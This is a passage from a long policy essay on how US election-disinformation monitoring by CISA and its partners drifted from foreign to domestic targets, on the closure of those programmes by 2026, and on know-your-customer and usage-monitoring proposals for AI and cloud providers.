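Everyone accepts that the monitoring work spread from CISA to the Center for Internet Security and the research groups. The most contested question is whether those groups were acting for CISA. The evidence that they were in close contact with CISA is much better than the evidence that CISA directed them.

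### The difficulty of establishing foreign origin

An agency that wants to deal only with foreign rumours has to tell quickly which rumours are foreign. The Election Integrity Partnership wrote that tracing an information operation can take weeks or months. Its analysts logged 269 tickets in the two months to 1 November 2020 and another 240 in the next three days.

Speed is only part of the problem. When foreign rumours are rare, even a fairly good test will mostly pick out domestic ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rumours start abroad. A test catches 80 percent of these and wrongly marks 10 percent of the rest as foreign. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

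| | Marked foreign | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started abroad | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Started in the United States | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 rumours that the test marks as foreign, 95 are domestic, or about 70 percent. The general formula is:

domestic share of marked cases = (1 − p)f ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of rumours that start abroad, s is the share of foreign rumours the test catches, and f is the share of domestic rumours it wrongly marks as foreign. In the example this gives 0.095 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.70.

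Catching more of the foreign rumours barely helps. A test that caught all 50 would still produce a list that was 66 percent domestic. Cutting the rate of false marks from 10 percent to 1 percent would bring the domestic share down to 19 percent, but that requires much better evidence about each rumour, which takes time to gather. The domestic share also rises as foreign rumours become rarer. If only 1 percent start abroad, a little above the share the partnership found among its tickets, the original test yields a list about 93 percent domestic.

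Any programme against foreign influence will therefore sweep in some Americans, but this is a weak excuse for CISA. In the same table, the test leaves 855 of the 950 domestic rumours alone. Scully's team used no test, so all 950 would have been eligible for forwarding. Even a poor check would have spared about nine in ten of the Americans concerned.

As Scully said, attribution was not CISA's job, but CISA worked with people who did it. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, CISA joined weekly calls on election disinformation with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence before the vote. Nothing in the auditors' account suggests that anyone used those calls to sort the officials' reports.

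Amplification blurs the line between foreign and domestic. If an American invents a claim and Russian accounts spread it, the claim is domestic in origin but partly foreign in reach, and a foreign-only rule would have to specify which counts. In 2016 the reverse often happened, with Americans retweeting Russian posts. This ambiguity was probably a minor factor in 2020, though, because researchers could sometimes tell whether activity was foreign, and what they found was domestic. That October, during the campaign, the partnership published an analysis of who was amplifying a story about ballots. The Senate Commerce Committee quotes DiResta's conclusion that the vast majority of voting misinformation was domestic.

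### A target defined by content

Monitors who define their target by what a post claims don't need to know who is behind it. The Election Integrity Partnership called its framework "content-centric" and used it to compare platforms' rules, which also depend largely on content. Analysts therefore looked for foreign involvement only after a post had a ticket.

One ticket concerned "Sharpiegate", the claim that officials had made voters use marker pens that would invalidate their ballots. The partnership noted that some of the stories it tracked grew out of honest concerns or genuine misunderstandings. Because its scope was defined by content, it covered a voter's honest mistake about marker pens as well as Iran's faked hacking video.

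Defining the target by content explains the change in whose activity was covered more directly than any other cause. It does not explain the spread to new subjects, because a content definition can be limited to one subject. The partnership closed tips about general politics, and only 1 percent of its tickets related to COVID-19, although the pandemic was changing how Americans voted. CISA's three MDM categories, by contrast, set no limit on subject.

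Limiting monitoring to foreign actors has its own weaknesses. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had a purely foreign mandate, yet two American news outlets sued over its partners' work. If officials had kept to foreign actors, they would have avoided most of the problem with forwarded posts, but they would still have needed a rule about what their partners did with the help they received.

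### Election officials wanted help

In 2020, the roughly 10,000 local jurisdictions that run American elections were rewriting their procedures for the pandemic, sometimes after late court rulings. No agency had the job of assessing rumours for them. According to Scully, CISA stepped in because local officials asked it to, and it never wanted the job. Its decision to give the job up fits that account.

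The officials' reports are harder to defend. Weingarten describes one that CISA passed to Twitter about a user who had claimed that mail-in voting was insecure. It called for "swift removal" of the user's posts and continued monitoring of the account. Twitter replied that it had acted under its election rules. Another report concerned an obvious parody account of Colorado's state government that had 56 followers. Officials who run an election have an interest in stopping both false claims about when polls close and criticism of how they run the election. CISA forwarded their reports unedited, so it had no step for separating the two.

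The demand was also not universal. The partnership noted that some states sent in many reports and others few or none, and two national associations of election officials advised CISA to stop doing this work. The Center for Internet Security took over the forwarding, which suggests that officials needed the service more than they needed a federal agency to provide it.

Calling the lack of a responsible agency a "critical gap", as the partnership did, is also a problem because the lack was partly deliberate. The partnership's own report gave the First Amendment as one reason for it.

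### Partners outside government

Together, the organisations could do more than CISA could have done alone, without any of them exceeding its own limits, because each could do something that another could not. The researchers could search for suspect posts, which CISA did not want to do. They had few contacts in county election offices, but the Center for Internet Security had many. Only the platforms could take posts down. Scully testified, in a passage quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, that CISA set up meetings between the Stanford researchers, the Center and election officials to discuss how they would work together.

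The researchers reply, correctly, that they had their own reasons for studying rumours and their own right to report them. The partners' involvement also explains only part of the widening, because CISA was notifying platforms two years before the partnership existed. The partners did more to keep the work going than to start it.

### A method that was cheap to reuse

Koops relates function creep to older ideas such as "policy spillovers", in which an approach adopted for one problem carries over to a neighbouring one. CISA already had a team, three categories and a format for public guides, so covering a new subject took little extra work. The team produced a COVID-19 disinformation toolkit and, according to Weingarten's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, regular reports for private partners on false claims about the pandemic.

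DHS as a whole did the same with Ukraine. The memo accompanying the *Disinformation Governance Board Charter* (2023) enclosed a playbook for countering misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM) "in a unified way across the Department" as the crisis there developed. The copy that Grassley and Hawley cite is version 12, dated 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion. Much of the playbook may have concerned Russian propaganda, so it is better evidence of a new subject than of new American targets.

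CISA published guides on several subjects but limited switchboarding, the forwarding of reports about individual posts, to elections. This is roughly what one would expect if the amount of work mattered. A team can write a guide to vaccine rumours in office hours and leave it on a website, while forwarding reports meant shifts at night and at weekends. Scully said CISA dropped switchboarding as "very resource intensive", which is compatible with the idea that extending the guides to new subjects took little work.

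The AI Now Institute essay attributes function creep to both "technical mutability and political entanglement", and objects to explanations that stop at technical convenience. Even when a system is easy to reuse, somebody has to want the new use. The Washington Times reported that the government set up the Global Engagement Center in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and that Congress then expanded its work to foreign disinformation in a defence act. This was a larger reuse than anything CISA did, but it was hardly creep at all by Koops's definition, because legislators had voted for it.

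### No end date

DHS created its task force to focus on the 2018 midterm elections, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. After the elections, CISA made the task force permanent. The Election Integrity Partnership described its aim narrowly, as defending the 2020 vote. In its final report, it said that the conditions behind its creation "have not abated, and in fact may have worsened". By then its partners were tracking vaccine rumours, and the partnership returned for the 2022 elections.

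Neither body had said beforehand what finding would justify stopping. The partnership found almost no foreign involvement in its tickets, which might have counted as such a finding. If the programme's purpose was to counter foreign influence, this could have been a reason to shrink it or leave the domestic cases to someone else, but if its purpose was to counter false claims of any origin, it was a reason to continue.

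Koops also connects function creep with ratchet effects, where expansion is easy and contraction is hard. In one small example, a CISA official told auditors from the DHS Office of Inspector General that the agency would make no major change in how it countered disinformation until new leadership gave guidance. Its existing work continued in the meantime.

A renewal date in early 2021 would have required officials to tell Congress what they had found and whose posts they had been sending to companies, though Congress might still have renewed the task force without much thought. Forwarding and the Disinformation Governance Board both ended without a sunset clause, but not through any dependable form of review. Forwarding ended because of its workload, or perhaps the political risk, and the board ended because of a public row.

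### Overseers who asked for coordination

In its August 2022 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked for a unified strategy against disinformation and suggested new subjects for it, including rumours about COVID-19 vaccines and fears of food and supply shortages. A month earlier, in an audit of work on domestic terrorism, the office had found that the department lacked access to information it needed and could do more to compile and track what it had (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). DHS agreed with all six recommendations.

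The department's managers thought in similar terms. A draft charter that DHS (2023) released under freedom-of-information law gave the Disinformation Governance Board the job of keeping efforts "coordinated, deconflicted, and harmonized". The draft also mentioned compliance, but auditors usually measure a programme against its goals, and there is always more to do to counter disinformation. To managers judged this way, a legal limit on one agency looks like a gap that another should fill.

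These audits appeared after CISA had stopped forwarding posts, so they cannot have caused the widening, but they help explain why nobody corrected it sooner. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 call for more information sharing came early enough to have contributed. Some overseers objected in 2022. Republican senator Lankford (2022) wrote to Mayorkas in August and again in November about the plan to centralise "disinformation policing", and pointed out that the department's own advisory council had seen "no need" for the board.

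Political scientists use the term "agency drift" for the gap that can open between what legislators wanted from an agency and what it later does. In the usual account, an agency can move its policy as long as no coalition strong enough to pass a law would agree to move it back. This describes CISA fairly well. After the 2020 election the parties could not agree on what election misinformation was, so Congress was unlikely to pass a law either authorising or forbidding the work.

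The theory fits CISA's motive less well. It usually assumes that an agency takes the chance to pursue a policy it prefers, but CISA seems to have taken on forwarding reluctantly. The task looks more like one that grew because nobody senior decided how far it should go.

### Did the threat itself move?

The researchers explain it more simply, saying they followed the false claims to their sources. A few days after the 2020 vote, Stamos said that "almost all" of the election misinformation was domestic, and that the foreign activity was "nothing that is that interesting". Starbird said that after 2016 her field had concentrated on foreign accounts with false identities. By 2020 the focus was on real people with verified accounts, mostly American, who were not secretly coordinating. The Senate Commerce Committee quotes both, and a September 2022 report in which CISA's advisers wrote that attention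 had "shifted to domestic sources of disinformation".

There is strong evidence that most false voting claims in 2020 were domestic, even allowing for where the analysts looked, but weaker evidence that this was a change from 2016. Nobody ran a comparable search of American rumours in 2016. The Twitter study of that year's campaign found that Russian posts made up a small part of what people saw, so Americans may well have been the main source of false claims then too. Researchers had changed what they were looking for, but the political situation had also changed, because in 2020 a sitting president spent months telling his supporters that the election was being stolen. The partnership saw the attack on the Capitol as the culmination of such claims.

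Even if the harm did move from foreign accounts to American ones, that alone would not justify widening the monitoring. The original programmes were limited to foreign accounts partly because those were doing the most damage, but also because a government may act much more freely against another state's covert accounts than against its own citizens' opinions about an election. This is still true when the citizens are wrong or when there are many of them.

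The excuse is better for some activities than others. CISA's Rumor vs. Reality page answered false claims with accurate information, which required no power over whoever had started them. Forwarding a post with the wrong election date to a company is also fairly easy to defend. Forwarding the posts of someone who thinks mail-in voting is insecure is much harder to justify, and most of the partnership's cases were closer to this kind.

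"The threat moved" is therefore a reasonably accurate description of what the monitors saw, and it was a good reason to ask Congress for a new mandate. Koops would say the debate should have happened then, because the next small step would change the nature of the programme. In its 2021 report, the partnership recommended that the federal government establish "clear authorities and roles" for countering election falsehoods. By then CISA had already decided the question itself by removing "foreign" from the team's name.

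## What happened to the monitoring after 2024?

CISA stopped forwarding posts in 2022, but most of the other offices and projects working against foreign influence were still running at the start of 2024. By the autumn of 2025, the main ones had closed or lost much of their staff.

| Date | What ended | What it dealt with | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Most of the Stanford Internet Observatory's work | Foreign and domestic activity | Founding grants running out |
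| December 2024 | The State Department's Global Engagement Center | Foreign propaganda | Legal authority expired |
| February 2025 | The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Covert foreign operations | Other priorities and fear of "weaponization" |
| February and March 2025 | Much of CISA's help for election offices | Attacks on election systems from any source | Savings and duplication |
| April 2025 | The Global Engagement Center's successor | Foreign propaganda | Censorship of Americans |
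| April 2025 | National Science Foundation grants on misinformation | Academic research | Protection of free speech |
| August 2025 | The intelligence director's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Foreign operations | Duplication |

### How the offices closed

Stanford denied that it had closed the Observatory under outside pressure and said that some of its work, including research on child safety, would continue. But Stamos had stepped down as director in late 2023, the election research ended, and the cost of the lawsuits probably made the project harder to fund.

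The Global Engagement Center is the one body in the table that ended on a date fixed in law. In December 2016 Congress authorised it for eight years, and it let that authority lapse on 23 December 2024, after Republicans dropped an extension from a spending bill. The State Department then moved some of the staff to a new office with a similar purpose. The work continued there for almost four months, until Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office on 16 April 2025, saying that the government had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

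Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It bars federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging the speech of any American citizen and from spending public money to do so. The Constitution already forbade this, and the order did not close any offices. It also directed the Attorney General to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years. That period excludes the autumn of 2020, when Trump was president and CISA forwarded the best-documented posts.

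Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in a memo of 5 February 2025. The same memo told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agents law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made it harder to prosecute people who secretly spread propaganda for another state. In April the National Science Foundation said it would stop funding research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It cancelled about 400 grants that month, though many of them concerned diversity programmes, not misinformation.

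### The cuts at CISA

In February 2025 CISA placed on leave 17 employees who had worked with election offices, ten of them regional election advisers. Arizona's Democratic secretary of state complained to Trump that his state's adviser was among them (Fontes, 2025). According to KQ2, a Missouri television station, these advisers had helped local offices rehearse emergencies, test their cyber defences and assess the physical security of polling places, none of which involved reading anyone's posts.

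CISA also stopped paying for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sent election offices warnings about cyberattacks. According to the news feature *Trump zeroes in on election security*, CISA said that this and related cuts would save about $10 million a year and remove duplication. The Center for Internet Security ran the service, which election officials had used in 2020 to report suspect posts.

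Congress later told DHS to restore the service's funding, in the explanatory statement for a spending act of 30 April 2026. Such statements guide agencies but are not law. In September, Padilla and Morelle (2026), the senior Democrats on the two committees that oversee elections, wrote to DHS that the service still had no funding.

The losses went well beyond election staff. In *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine*, ProPublica reporters Mannix and Clark (2026) write that more than 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the agency, had been laid off or pushed out. The president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

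### Before the midterms

Election officials had less contact with CISA before the 2026 vote than in earlier years. The agency held a conference call with state officials on 10 August, 85 days before the vote, which the PBS presenter Geoff Bennett described as one of its first broad efforts to reach them. Ryan Macias, an election security expert who has consulted for CISA, told ProPublica that the agency was "literally nonexistent" in election work from 2025 until mid-September 2026, which slightly overstates its absence, given the August call.

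On 24 September CISA published an election security plan. Election offices have usually finished most of their preparations by then. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) lists the free services CISA still offered, including penetration tests, scans for software flaws and access to regional security advisers. The plan does not mention the information-sharing service that CISA had stopped funding.

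Some of the gap had appeared a year earlier. Karnowski and Smyth reported that California's election security agencies had received little, if any, help from CISA with a special election in November 2025. CISA's spokeswoman replied that its experts were ready to give guidance if asked. In March 2026, the White House said the whole administration was "laser-focused" on election security. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) quoted that phrase in a letter asking DHS how many CISA employees still worked on elections.

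States replaced part of what they had lost by working with one another, hiring staff and paying outside contractors, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Sharing the Facts About the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*. The Center's statement that much of the work continues in the states is notable because the Center is an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. A small county without a technology department has fewer ways to replace what it lost than California does.

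The channels for warning states about foreign operations also weakened. On 1 November CNN, which had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts, reported that these channels were at their weakest since the 2016 vote (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) also describe weaker cooperation between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry.

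By contrast, CBS News recalled that in 2024 CISA and the FBI helped states respond to bomb threats on election day, and officials quickly exposed fake Russian videos of election workers destroying ballots. Such contact can be useful even if an agency never asks a platform to remove anything, because a county official can tell that a ballot in a video is fake but usually needs an intelligence agency to determine that Russians made the video.

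### Did anyone miss a foreign operation?

Members of Congress still received intelligence on foreign influence. On 21 October, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, described a classified assessment to reporters. By their account, Russia was trying to damage the Democrats and voters' confidence, China was making more targeted efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active, but no country was trying to hack voting systems or alter votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They also said their access to intelligence had improved under Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

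The agencies could evidently still detect foreign operations. The documented loss was in telling election officials what they found. A similar problem arose in 2016, when an FBI contractor had analysed pro-Russian accounts but, as far as the Senate Intelligence Committee could tell, nobody told Twitter.

It is unknown whether the weaker contact let any operation succeed. No public assessment of foreign activity in the 2026 election appears to have been published by early December, and one may take a long time, since the government didn't release its review of the 2022 midterms until December 2023. The review of the 2024 election was finished in 2025 and was still classified this September, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that it had found Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns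 but no successful interference.

Even a published assessment would probably not settle the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains in *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) that official reviews have focused on how common influence operations are and how they work, because their effect on votes is so hard to isolate. The agencies also find it harder to count the operations they missed than the ones they caught. AI companies' reports provide some of the missing information, but only about operations that used their products.

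Many of the other fears officials voiced in 2026 were warnings about what might happen. In June, some voting officials worried that the department itself might threaten elections, according to Parks's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026). In October, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees prepared for Trump to blame foreign interference for results he disliked, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). These fears are evidence of distrust, which had practical effects of its own.

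One effect was that some states stopped sharing information with CISA. ProPublica reported that the administration, while reviving disproven theories about the 2020 election, declassified large numbers of records, including sensitive material that state officials had given the agency. A former federal cybersecurity official who now advises states told ProPublica that they would not hand over such material again. State officials had supplied the information so that CISA could help protect their systems, and the government's use of it to argue about a past election was function creep, or something very close to it.

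### The request to hack a voting machine

A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report its findings so they could go to the White House, according to two former administration officials whom Mannix and Clark do not name. CISA was not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws it found.

Looking for weaknesses in voting machines is ordinary work for a cybersecurity agency, and there can be good reasons to test a product without its maker's help. This request was unusual for its secrecy, for where the findings would go, and for the instruction not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws. One of the former officials feared that the White House might keep the results "in their back pocket" and use them to reject an election it had lost. The official was guessing at a motive, and the reporters found no written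 statement of one.

CISA never carried out the request. Its employees repeatedly told the appointees that the job was impossible, partly because the administration had just laid off the people who could have done it, and the appointees eventually stopped asking. As far as the published account shows, the layoffs did as much to stop the request as any rule did. A better-funded CISA would have had the skills to carry it out, though it might also have had more senior people willing to refuse.

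White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis responded that no other president had done as much as Trump for "free and fair elections", according to Raw Story's *Horror as Trump aides’ ‘mind boggling’ secret voting machine hack request revealed* (2026). Her statement neither confirms nor denies the request.

Around the same time, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence took voting machines from Puerto Rico and had them tested. Its contractor, Mojave, found no evidence that anyone had hacked them, according to Defense One (2026). Kurt Olsen, a lawyer whom Trump had made responsible for election security, then pressed for Mojave's work to end, but the intelligence office says the contract ended because Mojave had finished.

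Olsen also asked whether the Commerce Department could declare parts of certain voting machines a national security risk, which would have banned equipment used in more than half the states, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Miami Herald as *Trump officials tried to ban half of U.S. voting machines*. After a White House meeting, a political appointee put the question to the Commerce office that reviews foreign risks in technology supply chains. Aaj English's version of the story, *Trump officials tried to ban half of US voting machines*, reports that the office considered it and took no action.

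That office's powers are aimed at foreign threats, as the FBI task force's were, but appointees still tried to use them to decide which voting machines American counties could use. A foreign-only mandate is a weaker limit than it seems if officials can call a domestic dispute foreign. In a televised address in July 2026, Trump warned that elections were open to foreign attack and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, and the Chinese conduct he described was the legal purchase of voter rolls.

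ProPublica found in 2026 that at least 75 career officials with election-related jobs had left federal agencies, and that about two dozen appointees had arrived, many of whom had worked to reverse the 2020 result or were associates of people who had. The White House says that its changes make elections fairer and keep non-citizens from voting. In 2022 CISA's critics were mostly Republicans who feared what Democrats would do with the agency, but by 2026 most were Democrats making much of the same argument.

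### Screening the posts of visa holders

Executive Order 14149 refers to American citizens, and the government has since examined noncitizens' posts more closely. Most visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts since 2019. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make those accounts public, and told consular officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. In December it extended the public-account requirement to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. The department says that a visa is a privilege and that every visa decision concerns national security.

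Under these rules, officials screen applicants for their opinions. The old programmes were meant, at least on paper, to find posts that a foreign state was secretly behind. A student who criticises American policy under her own name is not running an influence operation. The screening does not repeat CISA's legal problem, because the government has far more power over whom it admits than over what its citizens say. But it shows that an administration opposed to monitoring speech can build a larger system for monitoring it when the speakers are foreign.

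The State Department also applied the rules to people who had done monitoring. According to Reuters, the department sent a cable in December 2025 telling consular officers to check whether H-1B applicants had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or misinformation research, and to refuse anyone who had helped to censor Americans. That month the department barred five Europeans from the country over alleged censorship. One was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index. The Daily Wire and The Federalist had sued over the organisation's ratings.

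The main court ruling concerns people already in the country. Associations of university teachers and scholars sued after the government arrested and tried to deport non-citizen students and academics who had spoken in support of Palestinians. At the trial in July 2025, a senior DHS investigator testified that his analysts had received a list of about 5,000 names to work through. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of people they accuse of hating Israel or Jews. Here too, a private group did the searching and officials used the results, but these officials, unlike CISA's, could deport people.

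Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee in Boston, ruled on 30 September 2025 that the officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out non-citizens for their political speech to frighten others. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the United States have the same free speech rights as citizens. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the associations that had sued. The plaintiffs avoided the problem that defeated Hines and Hoft because the government had acted against the speakers directly rather than through social media companies. The ruling does not cover applicants abroad, whose claims are much weaker. Three unions sued separately in October 2025 over the monitoring of visa holders' posts.

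### Was the backlash a correction?

Critics of the old programmes can reasonably argue that the closures corrected an overreach. CISA had stopped forwarding posts, but only on an internal instruction that a later director could have reversed. Its outside advisers had urged it to deal with false claims regardless of who made them, and the researchers wanted a permanent misinformation centre at CISA. No surviving judgment forbade forwarding posts, and the consent decrees came only in 2026. Anyone who thought CISA had censored Americans had little reason to trust it not to do so again.

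This helps explain why federal support ended for groups that rated American news outlets, but not the cuts to the regional advisers, who checked locks and ran exercises, or to the service that warned counties about hackers. By 2025 CISA had not forwarded posts to social media platforms for nearly three years, so the cuts to its election work mostly removed services that few people had objected to.

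The other reading is that the foreign-threat and security work was cut along with the domestic work because nobody had kept them separate. At CISA this is largely right. The team that handled Americans' posts sat inside the election security office, and the Center for Internet Security passed on both malware warnings and complaints about tweets. A new administration that wanted to cut the domestic work could easily cut the security work too, through carelessness or indifference.

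The FBI is a harder case, since its task force had a foreign mandate from the beginning, but that mandate did not limit the bureau as a whole to foreign posts. The Fifth Circuit found that before the 2020 election the FBI had also reported posts by Americans that gave wrong voting information, and that platforms took down about half of what it flagged. Separating foreign from domestic work in a founding document therefore offered little protection when the bureau reported both kinds of posts to companies.

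Neither reading fully accounts for Trump's own role. His first administration created CISA, and he turned against it after its director publicly rebutted his claim that the 2020 election was stolen, according to ProPublica. On this account, CISA provoked him most by saying that the vote had been secure, which was well within its job. If that was the main motive, CISA might have lost its election staff even if it had never dealt with social media posts. Strictly separating security work from work on posts would still have made the cuts harder to justify, because the administration could not have described a regional adviser's security check as part of a censorship programme.

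## Who monitors the use of AI now, and what might the law require?

While the federal offices were closing, AI companies kept finding foreign influence operations among their own users. They also look for fraud, child abuse and threats of violence, and they report some users to the police. The law requires only a small part of this. Governments have considered requiring more, and in late 2026 Canada's Parliament was debating a bill that would regulate chatbots directly.

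Debates about AI oversight often conflate three activities. Customer checks establish who is renting large amounts of computing power. Usage monitoring is the automated or human review of what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce. Scrutiny of developers, the main concern of the EU's AI Act, covers how companies build and test their models. CISA's history has little bearing on scrutiny of developers, because regulators can do it without watching any member of the public. That history matters much more for customer checks and usage monitoring, in which private companies collect information about people that a government may want.

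### How a know-your-customer rule works

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its customers are and, often, to watch for suspicious behaviour and report it. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades, mainly to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. When a company opens an account at an American bank, the process works roughly as follows.

1. Identify. The bank collects the company's name, address and registration details. It also asks for the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company.
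2. Verify. The bank checks these details against identity documents and official registries.
3. Assess risk. A local bakery gets ordinary treatment, while a company with an obscure owner abroad gets a closer examination.
4. Watch. The bank compares the company's transactions with what it would expect from such a business.
5. Report. If something looks suspicious, the bank tells FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules. It does not have to show that anyone committed a crime, and the law forbids it to tell the customer.

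Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. Some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now itself a crime. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that US institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, so private companies do and pay for most of the work.

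### Checks on who rents computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But in 2023 a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, and cloud companies had no duty to verify its identity. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap and to let the government know who was training the most capable models, including inside the United States.

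Their checks would apply only above a threshold, which they define as the total number of calculations a customer's chips perform. A cloud company can estimate this from its own bills:

total operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip

For example, a customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. These figures are illustrative, and real chips rarely run at full speed. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, which would have covered a handful of customers. They wanted regular reviews because a fixed threshold covers more developers as they use more computing power, and may miss a dangerous model as training methods become more efficient.

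A customer near the threshold would have to give its own company details and those of its owners, including home addresses and dates of birth, and explain in general terms what the computing power was for. The cloud company would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised to run existing models but seemed to be training a new one. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile.

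The proposed signs of high risk include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding and strong links to a "country of concern". Such a link could be an owner who lives there, a director who currently holds a post at a research institute there, or large amounts of data going to and from the country. Most of these signs concern foreign connections, but they also apply to American companies, so a California start-up with one such director could be reported to the government.

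The proposal has a privacy advantage over what CISA did, because a cloud company can count chips and hours without seeing a customer's code or data or learning anyone's opinions. This also limits what the company can learn about the customer's project. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, since both training a model and running one can use a great deal of computing power. A customer could also divide a project among several cloud companies, as some bank customers split their deposits. The companies would have to share information to notice, and US competition law may restrict that. The scheme would also miss small models with dangerous uses in biology or hacking, which Egan and Heim would leave to other safeguards.

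Egan and Heim call the scheme "a flexible foundation" for later regulation. If the government made safety practices compulsory, for example, cloud companies could check that a customer followed them before granting access. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. In their plan, cloud companies would keep records of large customers, verify in general terms what they were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. They also recommend extending checks from foreign customers to domestic ones working at the scale of the most advanced models, because some safety risks arise at home.

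### The cloud rule of 2024

The US government began with foreign customers. To counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Commerce combined both requirements in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

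The rule would have covered American companies that rent out basic computing resources, such as processing and storage, and the foreign firms that resell their services. Both would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, and looked into its beneficial owners. Each company would have certified its checks to the Commerce Department every year. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have had 15 days to tell the department.

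Although the rule's target was foreign, Americans would also have had to supply some information, if only to show that the rest of the rule did not apply to them. A cloud company cannot know that a new customer is American without asking. Unlike CISA, however, cloud companies would have determined whether a customer was foreign before reporting anything.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finish the rule on identity checks. It does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. American cloud companies still have reasons to know their customers, because sanctions and export laws forbid some dealings. A January 2026 House bill addresses foreign access to controlled chips through the cloud.

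### How AI companies watch their users

Usage monitoring is more intrusive than counting chips because it involves the content of people's conversations. OpenAI described its process in a 2025 blog post on ChatGPT and mental health. Software looks for users who seem to be planning to hurt others and sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism that users who had not expected anyone to read their chats reacted angrily.

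OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, adds a later stage for a small number of cases, in which investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. According to OpenAI, most cases involve only the company and the user, and usually end in a warning or a ban. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI admitted its safety features work less reliably in long conversations.

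How long companies keep conversations affects what they can later hand over. In late 2025, OpenAI said it erased deleted chats within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it ordinarily kept chats for 30 days, or five years if users let it train models on them. If a conversation broke its rules, it could keep the conversation for two years and the scores its safety software assigned for seven. Google kept chats with Gemini for 18 months by default. It could keep those that human reviewers had read for up to three years, detached from the user's account. Under these policies, a company could still hold a conversation that had drawn a safety team's attention after the user deleted it.

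Most people can use these services without proving who they are, with exceptions mainly for advanced models and age. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government identity document before they could build software on its newest models. It also estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 and applies stricter limits to them.

Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, the company answers a government request only if it has valid legal force or if someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). When OpenAI makes its own referrals, however, it decides which users to report, and no court sees the case first.

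### The October 2026 report on Russia and Iran

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, gives a good example of monitoring aimed at foreign influence. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

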